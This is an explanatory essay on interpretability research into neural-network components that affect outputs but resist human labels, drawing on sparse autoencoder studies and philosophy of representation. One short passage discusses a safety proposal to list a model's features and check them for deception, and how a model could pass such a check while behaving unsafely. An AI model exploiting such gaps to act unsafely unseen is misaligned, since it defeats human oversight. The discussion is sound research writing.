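# Interpreting parts of AI systems that have no human-usable content

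## What does it mean for part of an AI system to have no human-usable content?

Neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, learn their behaviour from data. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Interpretability researchers try to recover those rules. In mechanistic interpretability, they do this by studying the numbers inside a network and changing them to see what happens. Researchers usually explain a part of a network by matching it to a concept people already have, saying for example that one part "responds to French text" and another "detects the colour red". But some parts affect what the network does even though nobody can say what, if anything, they stand for.

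One example is in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied it with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and this one is number 14325. Researchers normally name a latent by looking for what the words that activate it most have in common. That does not work well for 14325 and the small group of latents like it. Their activity is hard to interpret word by word, and the words they make more likely are mostly oddities that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Even so, when Sun and colleagues removed 14325, the model became more certain about the next word. Removing randomly chosen latents had a much smaller effect.

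### How a transformer turns text into activations

Gemma, like most current language models, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this list as a shared channel called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it.

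A layer has two kinds of working part. Attention heads move information between tokens: at each position a head spreads a total weight of one over the tokens it can see, and brings in a mixture of what it finds there in those proportions. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on one position at a time and transform what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

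$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their share. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

Such a system contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, and they stay the same for every text. The network computes the activations from a particular text. A direction combines activations by multiplying each one by a fixed amount and adding the results. A single neuron is the simplest direction, where every amount but one is zero. A "component" is any part that a researcher picks out for study, such as a neuron, a head, a direction or a set of weights.

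This is enough to explain latent 14325. Its direction lies largely in a region of the stream that has almost no effect on the final matrix's output, so adding to it favours no particular token. But just before that matrix, the network rescales the whole stream to a standard size. A large amount of 14325 makes up much of that size, so everything else shrinks and the scores move closer together. The probabilities then spread more evenly across the possible next tokens, which means their entropy rises. Removing the direction has the opposite effect. To check this explanation, Sun and colleagues froze the rescaling factor and removed the direction again, and the effect shrank substantially.

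In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described single neurons that have large weights but little direct effect on any particular token. In a follow-up, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), researchers removed the top three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model. The spread of the model's predictions changed considerably, but the tokens it predicted hardly changed. Researchers therefore know where these components are, what they do and how they do it, but still have trouble saying what each one stands for.

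### Probes, ablations and patches

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes this point about models that do their intermediate reasoning in activations instead of written words. Readable intermediate steps can appear in these models even when the mechanism they suggest is absent.

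Finding out what the network uses requires intervening on it. Ablation removes a component, patching replaces its activation with the value it had on another input, and steering increases or decreases that activation. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) warns against assuming that setting a component to zero makes it absent, because zero can itself carry information. It calls for a justified reference value and for comparisons with random directions of matched size, since almost any large disturbance will change a model's output somehow. Ablation and steering can also give different results. A model may do a task well without a component, even though steering that component would change its answers.

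A latent can have a good label without a real effect on the output, the opposite of latent 14325. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a model that estimates where a neutrino came from. Some of its latents have a clear physical meaning, including one for bright, clean events. Zeroing that latent changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees. Removing unrelated latents that were active equally often changed it by 0.024 degrees, so the label explained nothing about the estimate.

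### The component and what it stands for

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the coastline is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers blur the two by using "feature" for both. Iwan Williams collected examples in an earlier post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. One well-known paper describes features as "connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, while another gives the colour red and a dog's snout as features, which makes them things in the picture. It is clearer to use "feature" for the property and "direction" or "component" for whatever in the network encodes it.

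A component has human-usable content if a person can state what it stands for and use that statement to predict, judge or change what the component does. A list of the texts on which a component was active fails this test, because it doesn't help a person predict what the component will do on a new text. A component also fails if its content is definite but no person can put it into words. Barez and colleagues allow for such content when they define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description".

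The definition does not cover function. It is useful to know that turning up latent 14325 makes the model less certain, but this only describes the latent's function. What the latent stands for is a separate question that may have no answer.

### Five things that a missing label can mean

A component that nobody can label may represent a familiar concept that no one has recognised yet, or a concept that humans lack. It may hold a variable that is meaningful only within the computation. It may perform a function without representing anything. Or it may be an artefact of training or of the method used to find it, and do nothing. These cases look alike to a researcher because each produces a list of puzzling examples.

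The most ordinary of these possibilities is that the component represents a familiar concept that people haven't recognised, often because they looked only at inputs. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a component that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but makes the model write about war when amplified. Neither fact gives a good label alone, but together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars. The researchers tested descriptions by asking a second model which of three batches of text came from amplifying the component described, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one set of Gemma 2 latents, descriptions based on the most activating texts passed 49% of the time, and descriptions based on the latents' effects on the vocabulary passed 56%.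 Looking at outputs also helped the researchers find texts that activate some latents others had considered dead. A new label would establish this possibility if it predicted, on fresh texts, both when the component is active and what amplifying it does. Failing to find such a label is weak evidence against the possibility, because the result depends heavily on where people searched.

That weakness makes it hard to establish that an AI system has a concept humans lack. Pierucci and colleagues, who take the possibility seriously, would look for a component that researchers can locate repeatedly, that has specific effects when they intervene on it, and whose labels keep changing while its behaviour stays the same. But a familiar concept that is hard to spot could also meet all three criteria. One good label would show that humans have the concept, while no single finding would show that they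 lack it.

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith describes another possibility, a variable that a computation needs but that matches no property of its inputs or outputs. For example, a program that has to repeat a step five times might keep a counter, add one after each pass, and stop when the counter reaches five. A researcher who collected the inputs on which the counter stood at three would find nothing in common among them, but anyone who had read the program would know what the counter was for. Smith argues that it would be surprising if every variable in a long computation had a meaning in terms of inputs and outputs. He does not claim to have found variables without one in a language model, and he sets aside apparent cases like a count of items in a list, because the list is in the text.

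A variable like this should be easy to predict from other activations and hard to predict from any property of the text that we can name. Patching in a different value should change the later steps in an orderly way, just as changing the counter from three to four would make the program run one fewer pass. Once someone has worked out the surrounding computation, the variable should also be easy to label, which we would not expect of a concept that humans can't understand.

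Sun and colleagues found two latents in the middle of Gemma 2 2B that may be similar to the loop counter. They point in opposite directions and behave like a switch. In one text, one side went with facts about a casino and the other with the search for a buyer, while in another text the two sides went with healthcare and a press conference. When the researchers steered the model towards one side, a judge model could nearly always match the result to examples from the same text, and was unsure only 4% of the time. Given examples from other texts, it was unsure 71% of the time. The pair looks like a register, a slot that holds the current topic and gets new contents with each text. Sun and colleagues could not rule out a single general property that all the texts share and people find hard to name, but in that case the examples from other texts should have helped the judge more than they did.

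Attention sinks are the best evidence that a component can do a job without representing anything. In many language models, a few tokens, often ones with little meaning such as a line break, carry activations thousands of times larger than usual. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* that, after rescaling, these tokens become nearly the same list of numbers whatever the text. This list is useful because an attention head's weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the head has no useful output. It goes to the sink token, which contributes close to zero and so leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

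A good test is to replace the component's values with a constant. If the model works as well with a fixed average as with the real values, the variation in those values carried no information that mattered. When Chen and colleagues did this in Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, its average score on eight common-sense tests stayed at 62.44%. In Mistral 7B the score fell from 66.9% to 65.8%, so the replacement does not preserve performance in every model. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes further support from training. When researchers trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit constant for its attention heads to use, the giant activations and the sinks disappeared.

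Some sinks, however, do carry content. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a small model trained so that the sink gathers content and broadcasts it to the other tokens. The paper cautions that large activations alone do not show that a head is doing nothing. Latent 14325 is also less clear-cut than LLaMA's sinks. It and its counterpart rise and fall with the model's uncertainty, so a constant might not be able to replace it, and one could argue that the pair represents that uncertainty. Whether it does depends on what counts as representing, which philosophers dispute.

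Finally, there may be nothing to explain. Pierucci and colleagues point out that if a network has $N$ possible internal states, there are $2^N$ ways to sort them into two groups, and most of these groupings need not have any significance for the network. Interpretability methods can still make such groupings look meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated scores of how well a label fits do not separate a trained network from one with random weights. Strong activity is also a poor guide to whether a latent affects the output. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) ranked latents by how active they were, then by gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each latent would alter the output. On average, only 18% of the top latents in the first ranking were also at the top of the second, and the paper concluded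 that the vast majority of latents have no influence on the output. That may go too far, since a gradient measures only small changes and a latent that scores zero could still matter if someone removed it entirely.

A component is probably an artefact if removing it has no more effect than removing a random one, and if it fails to reappear when researchers repeat the analysis. The first test should cover several outputs, because a component can have no effect on one and matter for another. Sun and colleagues devised a version of the second test for dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many people had suspected that these were by-products of the sparse autoencoder. Sun and colleagues removed the part of Gemma's activations that the dense latents describe and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. Far fewer dense latents appeared. When they removed an equal number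 of ordinary latents instead, the dense ones reappeared. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model, though the test cannot show that the model uses it. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer patterns.

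## When does an internal part represent something?

In machine learning, "representation" often just means a list of activations somewhere between a network's input and output. In that sense, latent 14325 is a representation, and so is everything else inside Gemma. Philosophers of cognitive science want a stricter meaning. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes William Ramsey's complaint that loose usage is turning the representational theory of mind into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If every intermediate step represents something, we learn nothing about a component by finding that it represents something.

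The stricter tests are easiest to compare with one example. In "The man with the children waves at us", the verb is singular because its subject, "man", is singular, even though the plural noun "children" is closer to the verb. Suppose a language model gets verbs like this right, and researchers find a direction in its activations that is strong when the subject is plural and weak when it is singular. Does this direction represent whether the subject is singular or plural?

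### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for when a system's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and leaves open whether they are strictly necessary or sufficient.

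The first criterion has a standard measure, mutual information:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$Z$ is the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), $h$ stands for the activations, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty. The last term is the uncertainty about the subject's number that remains for someone who knows the activations. Researchers usually can't compute it directly, but they can train a probe to predict the number. The probe's expected loss is never lower than that uncertainty. Suppose half the sentences have plural subjects, so that $H(Z)$ is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits would show that the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits of information about the number.

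To test whether a model uses the subject's grammatical number, researchers have to erase that information from the activations, leave everything else in them unchanged, and check whether the model gets worse at matching the verb to the subject. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the erasure moves both to 50%, the model was probably using the subject's number. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may also be worse, but the information about number has survived and the erasure has damaged something else.

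It is hard to erase one property without disturbing others, because the same activations carry information about many properties. Erasing grammatical number might also garble the model's information about which words depend on which, and a wrong verb would then be weak evidence that the activations represented number. Harding proposes training probes for the other properties too, and checking that their predictions hardly change. Existing methods only approximate this kind of selective erasure. One of them, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until new linear probes fail. Non-linear probes can still recover the property afterwards, and the method does nothing to preserve information about other properties. Sometimes two properties may go together so closely that no intervention can separate them, and Harding accepts that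 there may then be no fact about which one the activations represent.

The third criterion distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would edit the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, keep everything else fixed, and see whether BERT now rates the sentence as more grammatical. For the number direction to pass the same test, there should be sentences with singular subjects where the direction is strong and weakening it corrects the verb.

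*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls this third criterion redundant for its purposes. Yetman drops it too, and instead requires that a state carry information about something, that the system be able to exploit this information, that doing so enable robust behaviour related to that thing, and that the state play a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Using the example of a map of Toronto, Yetman argues that an accurate map can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A driver who lines up an accurate map's compass the wrong way round reliably gets lost, while a driver who never leaves the highways can rely on a map that shows only the highways correctly.

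These cases do show that success or failure at a task doesn't always match the accuracy of the representation. But Harding requires only that error be possible, and the map with the wrong side streets meets that requirement. Yetman's point about tasks is stronger. Harding defines representation relative to one task, whereas a map of Toronto helps explain journeys between any two places in the city. If the number direction affected verbs in a fill-in-the-blank test and nothing else, it could still satisfy Harding's criteria for that test. Under Yetman's conditions, researchers would also look for its effects elsewhere, such as on whether the model later writes "he" or "they".

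### What fixes the content

Even if the direction passes these tests, something has to make it stand for the grammatical number of the subject and not that of the nearest noun, and in many English sentences the two are the same. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) connects this difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. That correlation fits two readings: the state means "dog" and is sometimes wrong, or it means "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right.

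Nicholas Shea answers this by looking at what later processes do with the state. On his account, a state has the content that helps to explain how the system succeeds at a task, where a task is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. In the example, later layers use the direction to choose the verb's ending, and training rewarded endings that matched the subject. This worked because the direction correlates with the subject's number, while its correlation with the nearest noun helps only when that noun is the subject. The direction therefore represents the subject's number, and it is an error if "children" activates it in a sentence about one man.

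This makes content depend on history. Landau and Keren discuss Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human created by accident in a lightning strike. Shea accepts that Swampman's inner states would have no settled content at first, and would acquire it only as Swampman learned from feedback. By the same reasoning, a network that got its weights by pure chance would at first represent nothing, even if every probe and ablation gave the same result as in a trained network. This rarely matters in practice, since real networks have been trained. But Harding points out that language models go through several kinds of training with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning a task from examples in a prompt should also count.

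A system can exploit a shared structure as well as a correlation. In several language models, the activations for colour words are arranged roughly like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such matches are easy to find and ground content only if the system exploits them in a way that explains its success. A match with the colours could also be a by-product of a match with something else, such as the way people use colour words, and that other match might explain the model's behaviour better.

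Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, instead starts from the concept and says that a part of a model represents it if the part is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network could no longer solve sums it used to solve. To meet this definition, the number direction would have to be active for plural subjects, and removing it would have to impair the model's handling of plurals.

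Freiesleben found that Network Dissection, a well-known method, did badly by this standard. The original 2017 study compared the activity of units in image classifiers with regions that people had marked in pictures as showing, say, an airplane. It counted a unit as a match if the overlap was above 4%, and even its best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Follow-up work found that removing units reduced performance on particular classes by around 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units do not play the concept's role, and expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm. That prediction needs its own experiment, because when units duplicate one another, those that remain can compensate for those removed.

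Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used Freiesleben's two conditions as a working test for sparse autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. They reproduced basic steering, but its effects depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. They also struggled to distinguish latents with similar themes. A latent can therefore seem to play a concept's role in one setting but not in another.

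Freiesleben uses "represent" as scientists do when they say that the letter $m$ in Newton's law represents mass. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) calls this the relational sense and distinguishes it from the functional sense, in which a representation is a mechanism that affects behaviour or helps achieve a goal. Duede argues that a trained network as a whole represents its target in the relational sense, but only in the way a highly idealised model does. For example, physicists have simulated fluids with simple rules on a two-dimensional grid. The simulation captures large-scale patterns in the flow, although many of its parts match nothing in a real fluid. If networks are like this, we should expect them to have many useful components that represent nothing outside the network.

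### Processing that ignores content

The number direction is useful to later layers because of what it stands for, whereas other processing works the same way whatever its inputs stand for. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls the first kind content-specific computation and illustrates it with an image classifier that learns to answer "train" to one set of pictures and "cherry" to another. Learning how to treat trains doesn't help it treat cherries. Training has to fit both responses into the same weights, which is why learning a new category can ruin performance on the old ones.

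His example of the other style is a game-playing system with a memory. The system stores each situation it encounters, the actions it took, and the rewards that followed. When a new screen appears, it looks up the most similar stored situations and averages their rewards, giving more weight to the closest matches. The procedure is the same whether the screen shows a maze or a spaceship.

Someone could describe this look-up step completely without knowing what any of the stored screens show, so an explanation of a component that does this kind of work doesn't need a subject label. The pair of latents in Gemma that seems to hold a different topic in each text may be partly like this, if later layers handle its contents the same way every time. A missing label matters more in a content-specific step, where the state leads to one output rather than another because of what it stands for.

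Whether a network's processing counts as content-specific depends on the level of description. Every neural network multiplies activations by weights and adds the results, whatever the picture shows, so at that level all of its processing follows common principles. Shea's claim about content-specific computation applies to patterns of activity across a whole layer, which he takes to be the representations in these networks.

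### Rules that are written nowhere

Suppose the number direction does represent a plural subject. The model also follows the rule that verbs agree with their subjects, but it may have no part that encodes this rule. The weights that turn a strong direction into a plural verb may simply produce the right result. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation, in contrast to explicit representation, where some part of the system codes for the thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet does. In another of his examples, a programmer says of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The program contained no such statement, but the remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board.

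Lewis Smith applies Dennett's argument to neural networks in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. If a chess system contained a copy of the board, it would still have to choose a legal move on that copy, which is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If it looked up a rule about how knights move, something would have to apply the rule, and if that also worked by looking up a rule, something would have to apply the second rule too. To avoid an infinite regress, some machinery has to do the right thing without looking anything up. In a network, a collection of circuits and heuristics could produce correct knight moves this way, with no direction anywhere that represents the rule.

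The regress shows that not every rule can be explicit, but it doesn't show how many can be. In an ordinary computer, almost all of them can. The program is an explicit list of instructions, and the processor carries them out because engineers built it to. A network could likewise store the rule for the knight's move explicitly and leave only simpler operations tacit, so we need experiments to find out how much is tacit in a particular network.

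Good performance on new cases does not settle whether an internal part represents something. Yetman describes a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the tree of possible games. When they tested the model on games from the full tree, its moves were legal 99.98% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model had not just memorised a table of positions and replies, and Yetman argues that representation is the best remaining explanation. But tacit rules would also extend to new positions. Yetman accepts that such tests do not necessarily identify representation, and relies on interventions to find the states involved.

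One objection to Dennett is that "tacit representation" uses the word "representation" too broadly. If no part stands for the rule, the content has no vehicle, and researchers have nothing to patch or correct. Programmers already distinguish declarative knowledge, which a system stores as data, from procedural knowledge, which lies in how it operates. The term "procedural knowledge" seems to cover the knight's move without any mention of representation. Ramsey's complaint raises a similar worry, though he did not aim it at Dennett. A moving bicycle tends to steer itself upright, but few people would say that it represents the laws of mechanics.

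The objection seems right about the word, and Yetman's conditions support it, since they require a particular internal state that carries the information. But it doesn't affect Dennett's practical point that researchers who look for the component that encodes the knight's move may find only parts that each contribute to it, none of which can be labeled "how knights move".

### Representation as a scientist's tool

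All these tests assume that a component either has or lacks a special property of representing something. Richmond, writing about neuroscience in *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks this assumption is unnecessary and that we can understand how talking about representation helps scientists without defining representation.

Someone trying to work out how an unfamiliar computer found on a beach operates would probably describe its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and some of its circuits as AND gates. They could then use the structure of logic to model how the parts affect one another. Similarly, researchers studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships, describe a pin moving in a slot in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion. Richmond's answer to whether the pin really represents the moon is "maybe", but the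 description helps explain how the device works either way.

For the number direction, the borrowed structure comes from grammar. Calling the direction "subject number" suggests that it has two main settings, that the subject determines the setting, that nouns between the subject and the verb do not change it, and that the setting controls the verb's form. Researchers can test each of these claims by intervening. Richmond calls the account realist, and the description can be wrong, because it has to fit the system's actual causal structure.

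Robert Cummins, another philosopher, called the unexplained use of mental content an "explanatory loan", meaning that a theory that relies on it must eventually explain what representation is. Richmond would answer that the explanation never depended on a special property, so the theory doesn't need such an account. But if "number of the subject" and "number of the nearest noun" modelled the network equally well, Richmond would have no deeper fact for choosing between them, whereas Shea could still ask which one explains why training kept the direction.

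### Components that matter but have no label

These accounts clarify how to test whether latent 14325 represents Gemma's uncertainty. The effect of removing it could be just a by-product of the rescaling. Fixing it at its average value, as in the test on attention sinks, would be more informative because that removes only its variation. If Gemma then became too confident where the next word is hard to predict, and not confident enough where it is easy, the model had been using information about how predictable the text is. That would largely satisfy Harding's second criterion. The latent would probably also count as a representation on Shea's account, because training on next words penalises confident mistakes, so tracking predictability would help to explain the model's success. The latent would then have a content that people can state.

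A harder case is a component whose variation clearly affects the output but which no proposed description fits. Harding's criteria don't yet settle whether it represents anything, because information and use are both defined for a particular property, and training a probe for that property requires labelled examples. The property need not be familiar, and Harding expects some relevant ones to be "quite 'alien'". But until someone can sort examples by the property, interventions show only that the component affects the output.

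Shea's account allows a firmer answer, because content depends on what later processes do with the component and on what explains their success. The component could therefore have a definite content that nobody can put into words. It would have no content if the best explanation of its usefulness described only how the network handles the component's values, without mentioning any condition that those values track.

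Freiesleben could also allow that the component represents something, since he thinks networks probably learn some concepts that humans do not use. Such a concept would not be human in his sense, which requires that at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. His first condition, which calls for instances of the concept, would also be hard to check.

If Dennett's picture fits, an unlabelled component may be one of many parts that together produce behaviour in line with a rule. The rule might be easy to state even though there is no answer to what this one part stands for. For Richmond, the lack of a label means nobody has found a familiar domain whose structure helps to model what the component does. Calling it a representation would then not help researchers, and they would do better to describe its causes and effects directly.

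## How much of a network can be described in human concepts?

Nobody has directly measured what fraction of a network's components match concepts people already have. If nearly all of them did, researchers could treat latent 14325 as an oddity and deal with it separately, but if only a small fraction did, explaining networks by naming their parts would miss most of what they compute. Researchers have measured how much of a network's activations particular methods can describe. Of two recent methods that put activations into words, one describes under 10% and the other 60 to 80%. The gap is wide largely because the methods differ in what counts as a description.

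### Methods that start from a concept

The older methods need a person to choose the concepts first. Network Dissection, which Freiesleben criticised, uses a fixed list of objects, parts, textures, materials and colours. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from 2018, works with any concept the user can illustrate. Someone interested in stripes collects pictures with and without them, finds a direction in the activations that separates the two sets, and measures how much a small step in that direction changes the classifier's score for an answer such as "zebra". Because both methods depend on categories that people supply, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, they can show that a concept is in a network but not how much else is there.

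### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who wanted to derive the list of concepts from the network itself first looked at single neurons. This often failed because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

A layer with only two activations can encode three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. The network can treat anything below zero as absent, so it reads all three features correctly. If the first two are both present with strength 1, each measures 0.5, which is too low but still usable. If all three are present at that strength, they cancel out and both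 activations are zero, as if no feature were present. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at a time. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, enough for a very large number of directions that barely overlap.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from the activations alone. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. A sparse one has a middle layer much wider than its input, but only a few entries in that layer can be active at once. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

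$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is the network's list of activations, $z$ gives the strength of each latent, and $\sigma$ sets most of those strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

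$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that without it the encoder could produce sparse labels that do not preserve the original activation. The second term, $S(z)$, penalises using many latents. Early versions penalised the sum of all the latents' strengths, which also made the reconstructions systematically too small. A later version, JumpReLU, gives each latent a threshold and penalises the number of latents that exceed theirs. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest latents and needs no penalty. In one autoencoder that Engels and colleagues studied, about 60 of 16,000 latents were active on a typical token.

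Neither term in a sparse autoencoder's loss measures whether a person can understand a latent or whether the network uses it. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce latents with both properties. Any such autoencoder may also fail to separate two features that always occur together in the data, because separating them does not improve reconstruction.

### How latents get their labels

For a few latents, a researcher can read the texts that activate each one most and write down what those texts have in common. But as Ronge and colleagues recount, the largest autoencoder that Anthropic trained for its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had around 34 million latents for a single layer. At that scale, language models have to write the labels. One model reads texts on which a latent is active and proposes a label. A model given only that label then predicts how active the latent will be on other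 texts. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

These scores can be very low. When researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). These were single neurons, which should be hard to label if superposition is common. The score also depends on the model making the predictions, so a high score may partly reflect that model's skill at guessing patterns. More recent tests require less, such as a yes-or-no judgement about whether a given text activates the latent.

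All these tests check whether a label predicts when a latent is active, but not what the latent does to the output. A label can therefore score perfectly without passing the second half of the test for human-usable content.

### Directions and meanings

Arguments for sparse autoencoders often combine the claim that networks encode variables as directions with the claim that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand without studying the rest of the network. Lewis Smith separates these claims in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

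The weak version of the claim about directions is that networks encode some or many of their features as directions, and Smith thinks considerable evidence supports it. The strong version, that networks encode all or nearly all of their features as directions, is much more speculative. Finding more examples of directions that work does little to establish the strong version, since researchers have mostly looked for such examples.

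Even if the strong version is true and a network computes entirely with directions, many of those directions could hold variables like the loop counter, which make sense only to someone who knows the surrounding computation. Smith calls the further claim, that each direction has a single meaning, the monosemanticity assumption. Someone who accepts both claims should expect a long enough list of labelled directions to describe the network completely.

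One proposal for AI safety depends on that conclusion: list all of a model's features and check whether each one is safe. Smith finds versions of it in two influential texts, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams*, and argues that it may not be a good strategy if the strong hypothesis is false. A model could pass the check and still behave unsafely because of something that wasn't on the list, such as one of the tacit rules that Dennett described.

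It is also unclear what a complete list would contain. "Dog" looks like a simple concept, but so does "greyhound", and nothing determines whether a network should have a direction for each, or one for dogs and some way of varying it. A longer list can also be a worse description. In Smith's example, a model encodes coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large autoencoder might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination such as "red circle". It would reconstruct the activations well, but its list would hide that the model handles colour and shape separately. At the extreme, an autoencoder could have one latent for every training example, which would explain nothing.

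Smith also objects that a direction's meaning can depend on where the network uses it. He studied how some small language models handle relative clauses, and found several latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that most strongly activated these latents suggested something narrower. Someone who labelled the latents from those texts would have missed their role in the sentences Smith studied.

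A supporter of the safety proposal could answer part of this by saying that a checker doesn't need the one correct way of dividing up concepts. Latents for several kinds of deception, or a single broad one, might be enough to raise an alarm. The objection about behaviour that no latent encodes is harder to answer, because a longer list of latents doesn't help. Smith himself works on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind and thinks they can be useful without the strong hypothesis.

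### What autoencoders leave out

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2024 that the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders falls as the number of latents grows, but seems to level off above zero. If it does, having too few latents can't be the only reason sparse autoencoders miss features. Engels and colleagues then studied the error, using about 247,000 activations from each of several settings in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

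They tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map, which can only multiply activations by fixed amounts and add them up. Such a map should do well if the autoencoder has missed some ordinary directions, because the missing part is then a simple function of the activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant as autoencoders got wider, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. In some other layers it fell a little.

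To see whether the two kinds of error differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the nonlinear error left about 59% of its data unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These differences are small, but the nonlinear error did contribute to worse predictions by the model, roughly in proportion to its size. A better method for choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Assuming the trend continues at larger sizes, adding more latents will not remove the nonlinear error.

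This remainder may include concepts that people already have. Engels and other colleagues had earlier found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single direction can't capture a circle, even though people readily understand the days of the week. Failure to reconstruct an activation is therefore evidence against the claim about directions, but little evidence about whether a person could understand the missing part.

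### Whether the latents belong to the network

An autoencoder's latents might also reflect the autoencoder more than the network it describes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only their random initial weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. They found the same pattern across three language models, two datasets and several types of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than older ones that penalise the total strength of the latents, even at the same sparsity.

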